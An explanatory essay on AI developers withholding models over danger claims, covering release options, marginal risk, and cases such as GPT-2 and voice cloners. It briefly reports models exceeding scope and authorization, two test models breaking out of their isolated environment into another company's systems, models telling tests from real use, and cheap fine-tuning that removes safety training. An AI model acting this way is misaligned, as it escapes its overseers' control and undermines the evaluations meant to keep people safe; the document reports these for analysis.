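# Withholding AI models as too dangerous, and how far to believe developers' danger claims

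## What does it mean to withhold an AI model, and why is the stated danger hard to check?

A developer withholds an AI model when it finishes the model but keeps it from the public, delays its release, or gives access only to chosen users. Companies do this for various reasons, including cost, but since 2019 several have cited danger. OpenAI did so that year with the text generator GPT-2, and Anthropic did so in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model that finds flaws in software. A danger claim is a developer's public statement that general release of its system would be hazardous. The developer knows the system best, but it also gains if people believe the system is powerful, and outsiders usually cannot use the system to check the claim.

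### Weights, and what a developer can take back

An AI model is a computer program that turns inputs, such as a typed question, into outputs, such as an answer. It learns from examples instead of following rules written by hand. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, describes a network of simple units in layers, where each connection between units has a strength called a weight. Training runs the network on billions or trillions of examples and adjusts the weights when it makes mistakes. The result is a very large file of numbers. Producing that file for a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, but copying it costs almost nothing. Whoever has the file can run the model or alter it by training it further on new examples, which engineers call fine-tuning.

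A developer can let people use a model without releasing its weights by keeping them on its own servers and answering the requests users send in. With this arrangement, called hosted access, the developer can monitor requests, refuse some of them, close an account or switch off the whole service. If it publishes the weights for download instead, it loses all of these controls. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) says that open-weight models have "no undo button". Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that a developer can ask download sites to stop distributing a model, but people who already have copies can still share them directly with one another.

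Publishing a model also lets others remove its safeguards. A model learns to refuse harmful requests through training, and more training can undo this. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites an experiment in which Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for under $200 of computing. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) reports that fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples has broken the best methods for making a model forget hazardous knowledge.

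Hosted access is less secure than the contrast suggests. *Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI* (2024) notes that some customers run closed models on their own premises. A developer cannot always cut those off. Weights can also leak. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service in 2022, and the weights leaked 12 days later. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of weights being stolen as of December 2025, though they cite research indicating that AI data centres may not withstand the most capable attackers.

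### The range of release options

Developers can choose from several arrangements between total secrecy and complete openness. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, sorted the systems that developers announced between 2018 and 2022 into six levels of access.

| Level | What outsiders get | Example | Can the developer withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | At most an announcement and samples that the developer picks | Google's image generator Imagen | There is nothing to withdraw |
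| Gradual or staged | Larger versions, or access for more people, step by step | OpenAI's GPT-2 | It can cancel later steps; downloads from earlier ones stay out |
| Hosted | Use through an app or website | The image generator Midjourney | Yes |
| Cloud or API | A channel through which other software sends requests to the model | OpenAI's GPT-3 | Yes |
| Downloadable | The weights, without some other parts such as the training data | Meta's OPT-175B | No |
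| Fully open | Weights, training data, code and documentation | EleutherAI's GPT-J | No |

The boundaries between these levels are not sharp. Solaiman counts the language model BLOOM as fully open, but Bengio and colleagues place it one step lower because its licence restricts what people may do with it. Staged release also doesn't quite fit in the list, since it describes how access changes over time rather than a fixed level of access. GPT-2, for example, began as a staged release and ended up available for download.

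Solaiman treats who gets access as a separate choice, which she calls gating. A developer can gate a hosted service, an API or a download. Gating a download works badly because one approved user can send the file to anyone. Kapoor and colleagues cite Meta's LLaMA 1 of March 2023 as an example. Gating a hosted service works better because the developer can revoke an account, although users may still share their passwords or screens. Restricted access combines hosting with gating, and is often called "trusted access".

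Developers can also widen access in planned steps. The Chinese company Z.AI did this with GLM-5.3, citing the risk of misuse. It first had vetted security partners test the model in controlled settings, then gave more users access through an API, and finally published the weights. This account comes from Tse and colleagues, whose framework Z.AI co-wrote with the safety organisation Concordia AI.

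A model can be called "withheld" whether its developer publishes only a few sample images or sells access to hundreds of approved companies.

### Marginal risk

A hazardous ability in a new model matters less if people can already get the same help elsewhere. Researchers use the term marginal risk for the harm that a release would add to what existing tools already make possible. The term entered the dispute over open models through a policy brief, *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models*. According to *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting at Columbia, the brief proposed comparing open models with closed models or with older technology.

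Kapoor and colleagues then turned the idea into a six-step procedure. An analyst names the threat and the people behind it, estimates the risk that exists without open models, and lists the defences already in place. The analyst then asks what evidence there is that the new model adds risk, how easily society could defend against that added risk, and which assumptions the answer rests on. The researchers checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found the analysis incomplete in six. They said that those six studies did not show added risk on their own, but that their analysis was not necessarily flawed.

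The group judged the marginal risk of open models to be low in one worked case, software that finds security flaws automatically. Attackers had long had automated tools for the job, defenders could use the new models too, and the group knew of no evidence that criminals had succeeded with an open model. It judged the marginal risk to be considerable in a second case, sexual images of real people made without their consent. People had been able to make such images in Photoshop for years, but a fine-tuned open model let people without any skill make them of a chosen person, and victims had already been harmed.

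Such verdicts go out of date. The finding on security flaws dates from February 2024, and two years later Anthropic was withholding Claude Mythos Preview because of that skill. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration also reached a provisional view in 2024. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, it held that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, and advised the government to build the capacity to monitor and act.

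Bengio and colleagues also warn of a problem with the measure itself. Each release shifts the baseline for the next, so small increases that are acceptable individually can add up. If ten releases in a row each raise a risk by 3 percent over the level before, the risk ends about 34 percent higher, though no single developer has done anything that looks reckless. Kapoor and colleagues concede that their procedure also does not weigh risks against benefits and cannot cover dangers that nobody has thought of yet.

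### What a danger claim asserts

Judging a danger claim requires knowing what the developer said, because the best-known wording often comes from a headline. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* (2026) describes OpenAI as declaring GPT-2 "too dangerous to release", a phrase people now apply to almost any withheld model. In autumn 2026 the news site Axios reported that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were worried about unreleased systems. IBTimes UK put "Too Dangerous To Release Safely" in the headline of *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn ...* (2026). Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* (2026), based on the same Axios report, described employees "questioning whether the technology has become too powerful for public deployment". The companies' own statements in these articles are much narrower. OpenAI's spokesperson said that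 new safety requirements could slow releases.

A danger claim usually contains three assertions, each of which can be true or false independently of the others.

A **capability claim** is a claim that the model can do something specific, such as break into a network or write convincing false news at scale. It concerns only the model, and a test can in principle confirm it.

A model's dangerous capability does not establish that the model would add serious harm in general use. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, and places the sources of risk upstream of the harm. A capability is one such source, and other things have to happen before anybody suffers. Kapoor and colleagues give the example of language models that supply accurate facts about dangerous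 pathogens. The same facts were on the internet, and two studies from early 2024 found that a model did not significantly increase access to them. Getting the facts may not have been the main obstacle to an attack anyway. Bengio and colleagues record that in 2025 several companies released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices. Saying that such help cannot be ruled out is a weaker claim than saying it would happen.

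A model can cause harm through misuse or misalignment. In misuse, a person uses the model for a bad purpose and it follows their instructions. In misalignment, the model acts outside what its developer or user wanted or allowed. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because of misalignment. In CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026), Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, says that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization". That fault could harm an honest customer, and a criminal could exploit it just as easily.

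**The remedy claim is that this form of withholding reduces the harm.** Let *G* be the expected harm if anyone may use the model, *W* the expected harm under the developer's chosen form of withholding, and *N* the expected harm if no outsider ever gets the model. The marginal risk of general release is *G* − *N*, and the withholding reduces expected harm by *G* − *W*. A leak of the weights pushes *W* up towards *G*. A rival that releases an equally able model pushes *N* up towards *G*, which leaves little harm to prevent. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the best closed models are less than a year ahead of the best open-weight ones. If they are right, withholding a leading model mostly delays the harm by some months.

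How well withholding works also depends on how the harm would arise. Restricting access addresses misuse fairly directly, because the developer chooses users it trusts. It does much less about misalignment, because a model can depart from its instructions even when its user is trustworthy. Harm from a model inside its developer's own company appears in *G*, *W* and *N*, so withholding does not change it. Two models that OpenAI was testing in the summer of 2026 have already caused such harm by breaking out of their isolated environment and into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. An Anthropic spokesperson conceded to Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", as quoted by IBTimes UK.

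A fourth question is why the developer withheld the model, and answering it doesn't settle the other three. A developer can have several reasons. Solaiman lists competition, intellectual property and misuse as reasons for withholding a system's technical details. A comment in the LessWrong post *ai 162 visions of mythos* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that Claude Mythos Preview was "very expensive" to serve and that it wanted to make the model more efficient before any general release. A model can be both expensive and dangerous, so a developer's financial reason to wait doesn't show that its danger claim is false.

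A developer's word is weaker evidence of danger when the developer has a motive to claim it. Suppose a reader thinks a model is equally likely to be dangerous or ordinary. The developer would announce a danger 90% of the time if the model were dangerous and 80% of the time if it were ordinary, because it benefits from the announcement either way. The announcement should then move the reader's odds of danger only slightly, from 1:1 to 9:8. Showing that a claim is self-serving is therefore a reason to look for other evidence, but it isn't evidence that the model is harmless.

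### Why outsiders cannot simply test the claim

Other evidence is hard to get, because the usual way to check what a model can do is to use it. Fully closed systems "can only be researched by the developer organization", Solaiman writes, and the samples a developer publishes may be its best or its most harmless. Outsiders can check more when a model is hosted, because they can try prompts and read the answers. Through OpenAI's API for GPT-3, outside researchers worked out model sizes that the company had not disclosed. With the weights, researchers can also retrain the model to find out how much harm a determined person could do with it. Tse and colleagues explain that ordinary testing through prompts gives only a lower bound on a model's worst behaviour, and that tampering with the weights gives a better idea of the upper limit. Checking a claim about what a model would do in the wrong hands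 therefore requires the kind of access that withholding denies. The same group says open weights also let people compare developers' claims with a model's actual behaviour, though Z.AI publishes such weights and so has an interest in saying this.

Outsiders can study much of the question of harm without access to the model, including which tools attackers already have, how good the defences are, and who would want to carry out an attack. They can also partly judge whether withholding the model works by watching how quickly rivals catch up. But they cannot check the model's capabilities, and the rest of the argument depends on those.

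The developer may also overestimate or underestimate the danger. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so the developer's own evaluations could miss a dangerous ability. Even accurate results don't settle how much risk is acceptable. Gipiškis and colleagues argue that a company's safety team or management should not decide this alone, and that the decision calls for an inquiry into what society finds acceptable. Such an inquiry has little evidence to draw on when only the company has the results.

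Waiting doesn't show whether the danger was real either. If a developer withholds a model and no disaster follows, that outcome is equally consistent with the company having averted a real danger and with there having been none. Release without disaster is better evidence, but *Beyond the Binary* cautions that, for open-weight models, the absence of catastrophic misuse so far "should not be mistaken for evidence of safety". A staged release helps somewhat, because outsiders can test what has been released at each step while the developer still withholds the rest.

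## What happened when OpenAI held back GPT-2 in 2019?

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI, then a nonprofit research lab, announced GPT-2, a program that continues any text a user gives it. Given a headline or the opening of a story, it produces paragraphs that match in subject and tone. OpenAI had trained it to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, essentially the weights described above. OpenAI published a technical paper and a much smaller version, but withheld the large model, the training data and the training code.

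OpenAI's announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), cites "concerns about malicious applications of the technology", listing misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or faked social media posts, and spam or phishing. It does not use the words "too dangerous to release". OpenAI called the decision an experiment and wrote that "we are not sure that it is the right decision today". It acknowledged that some researchers could rebuild the model and publish it themselves. It expected only a modest benefit from waiting, which was that fewer organisations could do this at first and AI researchers would have more time to discuss the consequences. Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, who later helped to found Anthropic, were among the post's authors.

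In February OpenAI promised only to discuss the decision again in six months. By May it had settled on a staged release, which it completed on 5 November (Synced, 2019).

| Date in 2019 | Version (parameters) | What OpenAI published with it |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | A technical paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Sample texts from all four versions, part of the training data and a simple detector |
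| August | 774 million | A report on the first six months and a template contract for sharing models |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | An updated report and a stronger detector |

(OpenAI's early posts label the three smaller versions 117M, 345M and 762M.)

OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages and also gave some researchers early access. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's own account of the process, describes agreements that let four institutions study the larger versions before the public had them. Cornell University studied whether people believed the model's text, and the Middlebury Institute of International Studies studied how extremists might use the model. The University of Oregon worked on bias, and the University of Texas at Austin worked on detecting generated text.

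### The reaction in February

AI researchers at the time usually published their code, data and models, so the decision was immediately controversial. The news site The Verge found three main complaints: OpenAI was stopping others from replicating its work, had overstated the threat, and had done too little to keep the press from exaggerating.

Anima Anandkumar, a Caltech professor who also directed machine learning research at Nvidia, made the complaint about replication most forcefully. She told The Verge that the decision had put academics "at a big disadvantage", because few of them could afford the computing to rebuild the model. On Twitter she called the decision "Malicious BS". Miles Brundage, who studied the social effects of AI at OpenAI, replied that the lab knew about this problem and was considering inviting more people to test the model. The four partnerships partly did this,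 but each required a long contract negotiation, and other academics had to wait until November for the full version.

Critics complained about the press coverage. One headline described an AI "so powerful it must be kept locked up for the good of humanity". Delip Rao, a text-generation specialist who had worked on detecting fake news, blamed OpenAI for giving reporters its version of the story under embargo, so that they wrote in advance and all published at once. Brundage replied that OpenAI had told journalists that the model sometimes breaks down, and had hoped they would notice this when they tried it. Mark Riedl, another AI researcher, went further in a tweet reproduced by Packt Hub, calling the episode a "win-win-win for OpenAI". This was an early version of the accusation that developers use danger claims for publicity.

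Brundage told The Verge that OpenAI had meant to describe both what GPT-2 could do and the risks of a broader class of systems, and conceded that "we should have been more precise on that distinction". The distinction matters because a warning about future text generators could be sound even if GPT-2 itself was fairly harmless. The announcement listed four misuses that OpenAI could imagine for "systems like GPT-2", but readers could not tell how many of them it expected from this particular model.

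### How convincing was the text?

GPT-2 was clearly better than earlier systems at keeping track of a long passage. In one standard test, a model has to supply the last word of a passage that makes sense only as a whole. Researchers score the test by perplexity, which is roughly the number of words the model is choosing between, so lower is better. GPT-2 scored 8.6, against a previous record of 99 and a human level of about 1 to 2. OpenAI also reported that GPT-2 produced reasonable text about half the time on familiar subjects such as Brexit, but sometimes made errors such as describing fires burning under water.

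Critics suspected that OpenAI had chosen flattering examples. In The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019), Stanford researcher Hugh Zhang criticized the best-known one, a news story about English-speaking unicorns. He pointed out that OpenAI had picked the best of several attempts, that the absurd subject made absurdities in the text harder to notice, and that the story gave the unicorns one horn in one sentence and four in the next. Zhang later added a correction saying he had looked at the wrong file of unselected outputs, and that the right ones were "much closer to the cherry-picked stories".

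Sarah Kreps of Cornell and her collaborator Miles McCain tested whether readers believed news stories written by GPT-2. The figures OpenAI quoted from their work at different times come from different tests.

- In its August post, OpenAI reported that 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2 articles credible, while 83% judged real New York Times articles credible. A person had picked some of the GPT-2 texts from a larger number, to imitate the way a disinformation team might work.
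- Solaiman and colleagues describe a comparison of the three larger versions. Each wrote 20 continuations of a New York Times article from its first paragraph or two, and the researchers kept the three or four most readable. Readers found the 355-million version's texts credible about 66% of the time. For the 774-million and 1.5-billion versions the figure was about 75%, statistically similar to the real article.
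- In October Kreps and McCain removed the human selection. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each version from the first sentence of an article about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship, and a program stripped out stray text such as advertisements. Two hundred people per version, recruited online, each read one story and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was. On a combined scale from 1 to 10 the versions averaged 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91, from smallest to largest. The difference between the two largest was not statistically significant.

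The October test is the most useful of these for judging mass production of fake news, since picking the best text by hand is slow. Readers often noticed errors and explained them away. One reader of a story by the 355-million-parameter version objected that it had the United States and North Korea fighting two nuclear wars, but nobody in the survey suggested that a machine had written what they read. The test has limits. All the stories started from one sentence about one event, the published averages include no real article for comparison, and people who find a story credible won't necessarily change their vote because of it.

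OpenAI took the small gap between 6.72 and 6.91 as a reason to release the largest version. The inference is sound, but only relative to a model that OpenAI itself had published in August. The larger jump, from 6.07 to 6.72, came with that August release, which OpenAI made before running this test. OpenAI wrote in its August post that the credibility results available by then made it "generally more cautious about releasing language models". Bengio and colleagues' warning about baselines that shift with every release applies here on a small scale.

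Middlebury's researchers tested whether extremists could adapt GPT-2. They collected four sets of texts (right-wing extremist, jihadist, Marxist-Leninist and anarchist), fine-tuned a copy of the model on each, and had the copies complete a sentence about the greatest danger facing the world. To check whether the output kept to each ideology, they counted characteristic words and used a program to group the texts by topic. The copies soon picked up the vocabulary and mostly stayed consistent, with some lapses. The right-wing copy, for example, attacked Christianity for several sentences before it returned to attacking Islam. The experiment supports the capability claim fairly well, and it shows why publishing the weights mattered, since this kind of fine-tuning requires them. The researchers had not yet tested whether human readers could tell the output from real propaganda.

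The danger of fake text also depends on whether anyone can filter it out. OpenAI's simple detector, based on the frequency of words and word pairs, correctly distinguished GPT-2's freely generated text from human writing 88% of the time for the smallest version but only 74% for the largest. A stronger detector, built by fine-tuning another company's language model, reached about 95% on text from the largest. OpenAI judged in August that a working system would need 99.9% or better. Suppose a website receives a million posts a day, 10,000 of them written by a machine. A detector that is 95% accurate on both human and machine posts would catch 9,500 of the fakes but also flag 49,500 human posts, so about five in six of its alarms would be false. Fine-tuning GPT-2 made detection harder. In a small sample, Middlebury found that an existing detector missed most of the text from its extremist copies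 of GPT-2. But the detector hardly ever mistook human writing for a machine's, so a few flagged posts from one network of accounts could still give an investigator good reason for suspicion.

Overall, the evidence supports what OpenAI said about GPT-2's ability. The model could write short news stories and propaganda that many people found credible and that software could not reliably screen out.

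### Would release have added harm?

Machine-written text adds harm only if propagandists and spammers lack convincing text, and Rao thought they already had enough. He told The Verge that people who spread fake news mostly copy and paste pieces of other stories, and that "you don't need fancy machine learning for that". Spam filters look at the wording, but also at signals such as the sender's internet address and recent activity. Rao accepted that people could misuse GPT-2, as they could any similar model, but he did not think OpenAI had spent enough time proving it was dangerous.

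Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student, gave the best contemporary answer to this in The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* (2019). He was less worried about long fake articles than about astroturfing, or faking popular support for a cause. Astroturfers had to either pay many people to write comments, which is expensive, or mass-produce them, which is easy to spot. Fake comments in favour of ending net neutrality rules in the United States had been easy to spot because nearly all of them followed the same format. GPT-2 could write any number of short, varied comments for almost nothing. It struggled to stay consistent over several paragraphs, but that would not matter in a two-line post.

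Rao and Zelikman disagreed about whether abusers are limited by the quality of their text or by the cost of producing varied text. GPT-2 added little if quality is the limit, because people already wrote good enough lies, but it might have added a lot if the limit is cost. OpenAI's later research partly supported Rao's view. Solaiman and colleagues found that the large platforms relied heavily on information about accounts, such as addresses, timing and who is connected to whom. This gave them "some reassurance" that better fake text alone would not be enough for major misuse. That reassurance is weaker for small forums, which may not have such systems.

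Zhang accepted that the technology could deceive people but thought secrecy was the wrong response. He separated destructive technologies, such as nuclear weapons, from deceptive ones, such as photo editing. Society has to restrict access to nuclear weapons because knowing about them doesn't protect anyone from fallout, whereas people who know about Photoshop learn to doubt the pictures they see. He concluded that the best defence against GPT-2 was to make its power as widely known as possible. Zelikman replied that people use photographs mostly to back up what they say in words, so general distrust of writing would do far more harm than distrust of photographs. Websites might have to verify every user's identity, for instance, and give up anonymous discussion.

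Zhang's argument doesn't fully support his conclusion, because OpenAI had already publicized GPT-2's abilities so heavily that it annoyed its critics. He also had to show that people learn more from a model they can use. As some support for this, he pointed to popular websites and artworks that people had made with other open models. He accepted that a short delay before publishing could be sensible for some deceptive technologies, if OpenAI committed to a date. He and OpenAI therefore disagreed less in practice than the titles in The Gradient suggest. Although OpenAI set no date in February, it released the full model within nine months.

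OpenAI also looked for actual misuse. It sorted potential abusers into three groups: people with little skill, people who could program well enough to build something like a spam tool, and "advanced persistent threats", the security industry's name for well-funded teams with long-term aims, often working for governments. It monitored websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate campaigns. Solaiman and colleagues report that some people there discussed misusing GPT-2 and a small number announced plans, but those involved seemed to understand little about the technology. OpenAI thought press coverage of its own warning had prompted the discussion, which had declined by mid-May. When OpenAI released the largest version, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

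This finding is useful evidence about amateurs and spammers, who tend to talk in public, but it is almost no evidence about governments. Solaiman and colleagues considered state-backed groups the most likely to have both the means and the motive for misuse, and also the hardest to observe, and OpenAI could not spare significant resources to track them. The researchers knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models. If one of those governments had used GPT-2 for propaganda in the summer of 2019, OpenAI's monitoring would probably have produced the same result. The monitoring also covered a period when the public had only the smaller versions, so it could not show what people would do with the largest.

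Machine-written propaganda appeared later. In May 2024 OpenAI announced that it had closed accounts belonging to five covert influence campaigns, run from Russia, China, Iran and Israel, that had used its newer models for tasks such as writing comments and articles. It said the campaigns did not seem to have gained a much larger audience by using the models. These cases fit the warning about a broad class of systems, which Brundage had wanted to keep separate from the claim about GPT-2. They are weak evidence about GPT-2 itself, since far better models were available by then.

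Clark came to a similar view of the forecast when he looked back on the decision in 2024. In an essay quoted in *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024), he compared predicting risks to trading on a financial market, where a person can be right about what will happen but lose money by getting the timing wrong. He thought forecasters were also poor at judging how severe the effects would be, and called this a serious problem for anyone who uses imagined future risks to justify current policy.

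### What did the delay achieve?

One day after the announcement, Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, estimated the value of the delay from what it would take to replicate GPT-2. In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019), he noted that OpenAI's previous model had taken a month to train on 8 graphics processors. GPT-2 had about ten times as many parameters, so he estimated that 80 processors could train it in a month, at a rental cost of around $50,000, or perhaps twice that with mistakes. He expected another organisation to need at least a couple of months.

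Howard thought those months were worth having. Security researchers who find a software flaw normally warn those affected before publishing the details, and he did not want AI developers to abandon that habit. But a $100,000 cost would stop small organisations that might study the model and build defences, without stopping the people he feared most, foreign governments running disinformation campaigns. He ended by saying he didn't know whether OpenAI should release the model.

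In June 2019, Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, announced that he had trained a model the same size as the largest GPT-2. According to Leahy's *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* (2019), he had taught himself the subject and spent about 200 hours and €600 to €800 of his own money on the project. Google supplied the expensive computing free through a programme for researchers. He planned to publish the model on 1 July unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to.

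Clark and two colleagues at OpenAI talked with Leahy for an hour but failed to change his mind. Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, succeeded. The LessWrong post *The Hacker Learns to Trust* (2019) quotes Leahy as saying that "at some point in the future, someone will create something truly dangerous". He thought researchers needed an accepted habit of caution before then, so that delaying a release for safety checks would be normal and others would respect the delay even if the worry turned out to be wrong. That reasoning would also justify holding back a harmless model, so his decision is not evidence that GPT-2 was dangerous.

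Leahy's own model was close to harmless. He reported in his *Addendum* (2019) that, with help from OpenAI, he had found it to be much worse than the original. On the last-word test described above, it had a perplexity of 109, worse than the record that GPT-2 had broken. He thought it was less dangerous than the smallest GPT-2, which anyone could already download, though using it as a starting point for a better model might save somebody some computing. Commenters on LessWrong called his restraint symbolic. His failure suggests that copying GPT-2 took more than computing power and a published paper, at least for one student working alone.

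Two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, got further after OpenAI's August release. *OpenGPT-2* describes how they and their colleagues adapted the code of GROVER, a similar system, collected web pages in the way OpenAI had outlined, and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Google provided the computing, which they valued at about $50,000. The students had no previous experience of language modelling. Their model's perplexity was similar to GPT-2's on most of the tests they ran, and they published the weights. They reasoned that secrecy offered little protection because many others could do the same, and that defenders needed such models to detect machine-written text.

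Howard's cost estimate was about right, but the delay lasted longer than the minimum he gave. The Brown model appeared roughly six months after OpenAI's announcement and before OpenAI released the original. Private copies were more common. OpenAI wrote in August that it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and Nvidia had trained a model with 8.3 billion parameters. The delay could reduce harm only while *N*, the expected harm without GPT-2, stayed well below *G*, the harm if anyone could use it. The two were probably close from the start for a government with money and engineers, while the gap lasted about six months for a spammer with neither. Solaiman and colleagues agreed that staged release mainly affects abusers with few or moderate resources, the same groups that OpenAI's monitoring had found to have little ability to do harm.

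The delay did produce some research on defences. Many critics had argued that defenders needed the full model, and the GROVER paper had reported that the best detector of a generator's text was the generator itself. But OpenAI's detector, which was 95% accurate, used RoBERTa, a Facebook model that reads text but does not write it, and it consistently outperformed a detector built on a GPT-2 of equal size. Defenders did need examples of GPT-2's writing, which OpenAI published in May. This weakens one argument for releasing the weights at once, though outsiders still needed them to study what fine-tuning could do.

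Because OpenAI withheld the training data, the Brown students had to reconstruct it. Their extra work had an unplanned benefit for other researchers, who began using the students' version, called OpenWebText. Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023) put its downloads at close to 500,000 a month.

Reproducing GPT-2 has since become much cheaper. In 2024 Andrej Karpathy, a former head of AI at Tesla, did it in 24 hours on a single rented machine with eight Nvidia H100 processors. Tom's Hardware's *Former Tesla AI Director reproduces GPT-2 in 24 hours for only $672* gives the rent as $28 an hour. The $672 total is about one seventy-fourth of what the Brown students' computing was worth five years earlier. A figure of $20 also circulates, but it applies to the 124-million-parameter version that OpenAI released on the first day. Karpathy's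 code could train that version in 90 minutes, as Willison (2024) noted in *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20*.

OpenAI had also hoped to change how other developers publish, and a few followed its example in 2019. The Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence and the University of Washington, which had built GROVER to write and detect fake news, at first held back its larger versions and gave researchers early access. Hugging Face, a company that distributes AI models, chose not to release a large GPT-2-style model of its own. AI21 Labs, a start-up, released only a version of its text generator the same size as the GPT-2 and GROVER models already public. Salesforce published its model, CTRL, with an analysis of the possible social effects. Zhang had feared that such imitation would end the field's open culture, while Zelikman had hoped it would make researchers more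 careful. Neither got quite what he expected that year, because other developers released language models larger than GPT-2 between August and November. OpenAI still completed the last stage of its release, saying it wanted to give future developers a full example of the process.

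## Did holding back image and voice generators keep the capability out of use?

Other groups needed about six months to match GPT-2 after OpenAI described it. In 2022, an open rival to the best closed image generators arrived sooner than that. When OpenAI held back a voice-cloning tool in 2024, start-ups were already selling similar ones.

### Image generators in 2022

In May 2022 Google researchers announced Imagen, which turns a written description into a realistic picture. Saharia, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding*, explained why they were not releasing the code or a public demo. They warned that people could use such programs for harassment and misinformation. They had also trained Imagen partly on LAION-400M, a set of captioned web pictures in which an audit had found pornography, racist slurs and harmful stereotypes.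 Imagen also tended to draw people with lighter skin and to match professions to Western gender stereotypes.

Only the warning about harassment and misinformation depends on Imagen working well. The other reasons concern its faults. Imagen was weakest at drawing people, which is what an impersonator would want it to do. Raters asked to pick the more realistic of an Imagen picture and an original photograph chose Imagen's just under 40% of the time. The figure rose to about 44% for scenes without people.

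OpenAI released a similar program, DALL-E 2, in stages. It admitted a small group in April 2022, began inviting a million people from its waiting list in July, and dropped the list on 28 September. The start-up Stability AI had already published the weights of Stable Diffusion on 22 August, so anyone with a good graphics card could make such pictures without a company's filters. Google and OpenAI had kept control of their own models for a few months, but they could not keep the capability out of use. The sexual images of real people that Kapoor and colleagues described came from open models like Stable Diffusion. Google began selling a successor, Imagen 2, to its cloud customers in December 2023.

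### Voicebox

The main danger of voice cloning is impersonation. Text-to-speech programs once needed many hours of studio recordings to learn a voice. Newer ones can copy a voice that wasn't in their training data from a few seconds of audio, which a scammer could take from an online video.

Meta announced one of these, Voicebox, on 16 June 2023. In *Voicebox*, Le, Vyas and colleagues (2023) describe training it on 60,000 hours of English audiobooks, with a second version for six languages. The model learned to fill in a hidden stretch of each recording in the same voice, using the surrounding sound and the full transcript. To clone a speaker, a user supplies as little as two seconds of audio as the surrounding sound and a new sentence for the model to speak in the gap. Speech-recognition software got 1.9% of the words wrong when it transcribed the results, compared with 5.9% for VALL-E,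 an earlier Microsoft system.

Meta's *Introducing Voicebox* (2023) gave "the potential risks of misuse" as the reason for withholding the model and the code. The Independent noted that Meta did not point to any specific harm. A claim that vague gives outsiders nothing to test. Still, withholding Voicebox was an exception to Meta's own policy, which counts slightly in its favour. The Stack pointed out that Meta had distributed its LLaMA language models to researchers that February and that its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, was publicly committed to open-source AI.

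Meta published audio samples from Voicebox and a paper detailing its method. It also described a classifier, a program that could tell Voicebox's output from real speech. That result is little evidence that the classifier could detect fakes from other generators, which were the only fakes the public was likely to encounter while Meta withheld Voicebox.

The paper was detailed enough for outsiders to start work at once. Ecosyste.ms' *Voicebox*, an entry in an index of open-source software, lists an independent version of the code posted under the name of Speechify, a text-to-speech company. Its programmers last updated it on 19 June, three days after Meta's announcement. The files come to 646 kilobytes, far too little to hold a trained model, so anyone who wanted a working Voicebox still had to find recordings to train it on and pay for the computing. Meta does not appear to have released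 Voicebox since. Several of its researchers later built *Audiobox* (2023), an audio generator that uses the same basic method.

### Voice Engine

OpenAI announced Voice Engine, which copies a voice from a 15-second recording, on 29 March 2024. OpenAI's *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024) was more specific about the danger than Meta had been. The company wrote that generating speech that resembles real people's voices "has serious risks, which are especially top of mind in an election year", and urged banks to stop using voice recognition to protect accounts.

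Much of the public had already heard Voice Engine. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024), the model had powered ChatGPT's spoken replies since September 2023, and since November it had also supplied outside software developers with six ready-made voices based on professional actors. OpenAI withheld only the ability to choose whose voice to copy. This matches the stated hazard well, because a ready-made voice cannot pass for the listener's boss or daughter, whatever text it reads.

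A small group of partners could use the cloning function. Doctors at Lifespan, a health system in Rhode Island, used it to recreate the voice of a young patient who had lost fluent speech because of a brain tumour, using a video she had recorded for a school project. HeyGen, a video company, used it to translate speakers into other languages in their own voices. Partners had to get the speaker's explicit consent and tell listeners that the voice was artificial, and they could not let their own users make new voices. OpenAI watermarked the audio to make it traceable and monitored how partners used the tool. It published samples and, in June, a short, general explanation of the model, much less detailed than Meta's paper.

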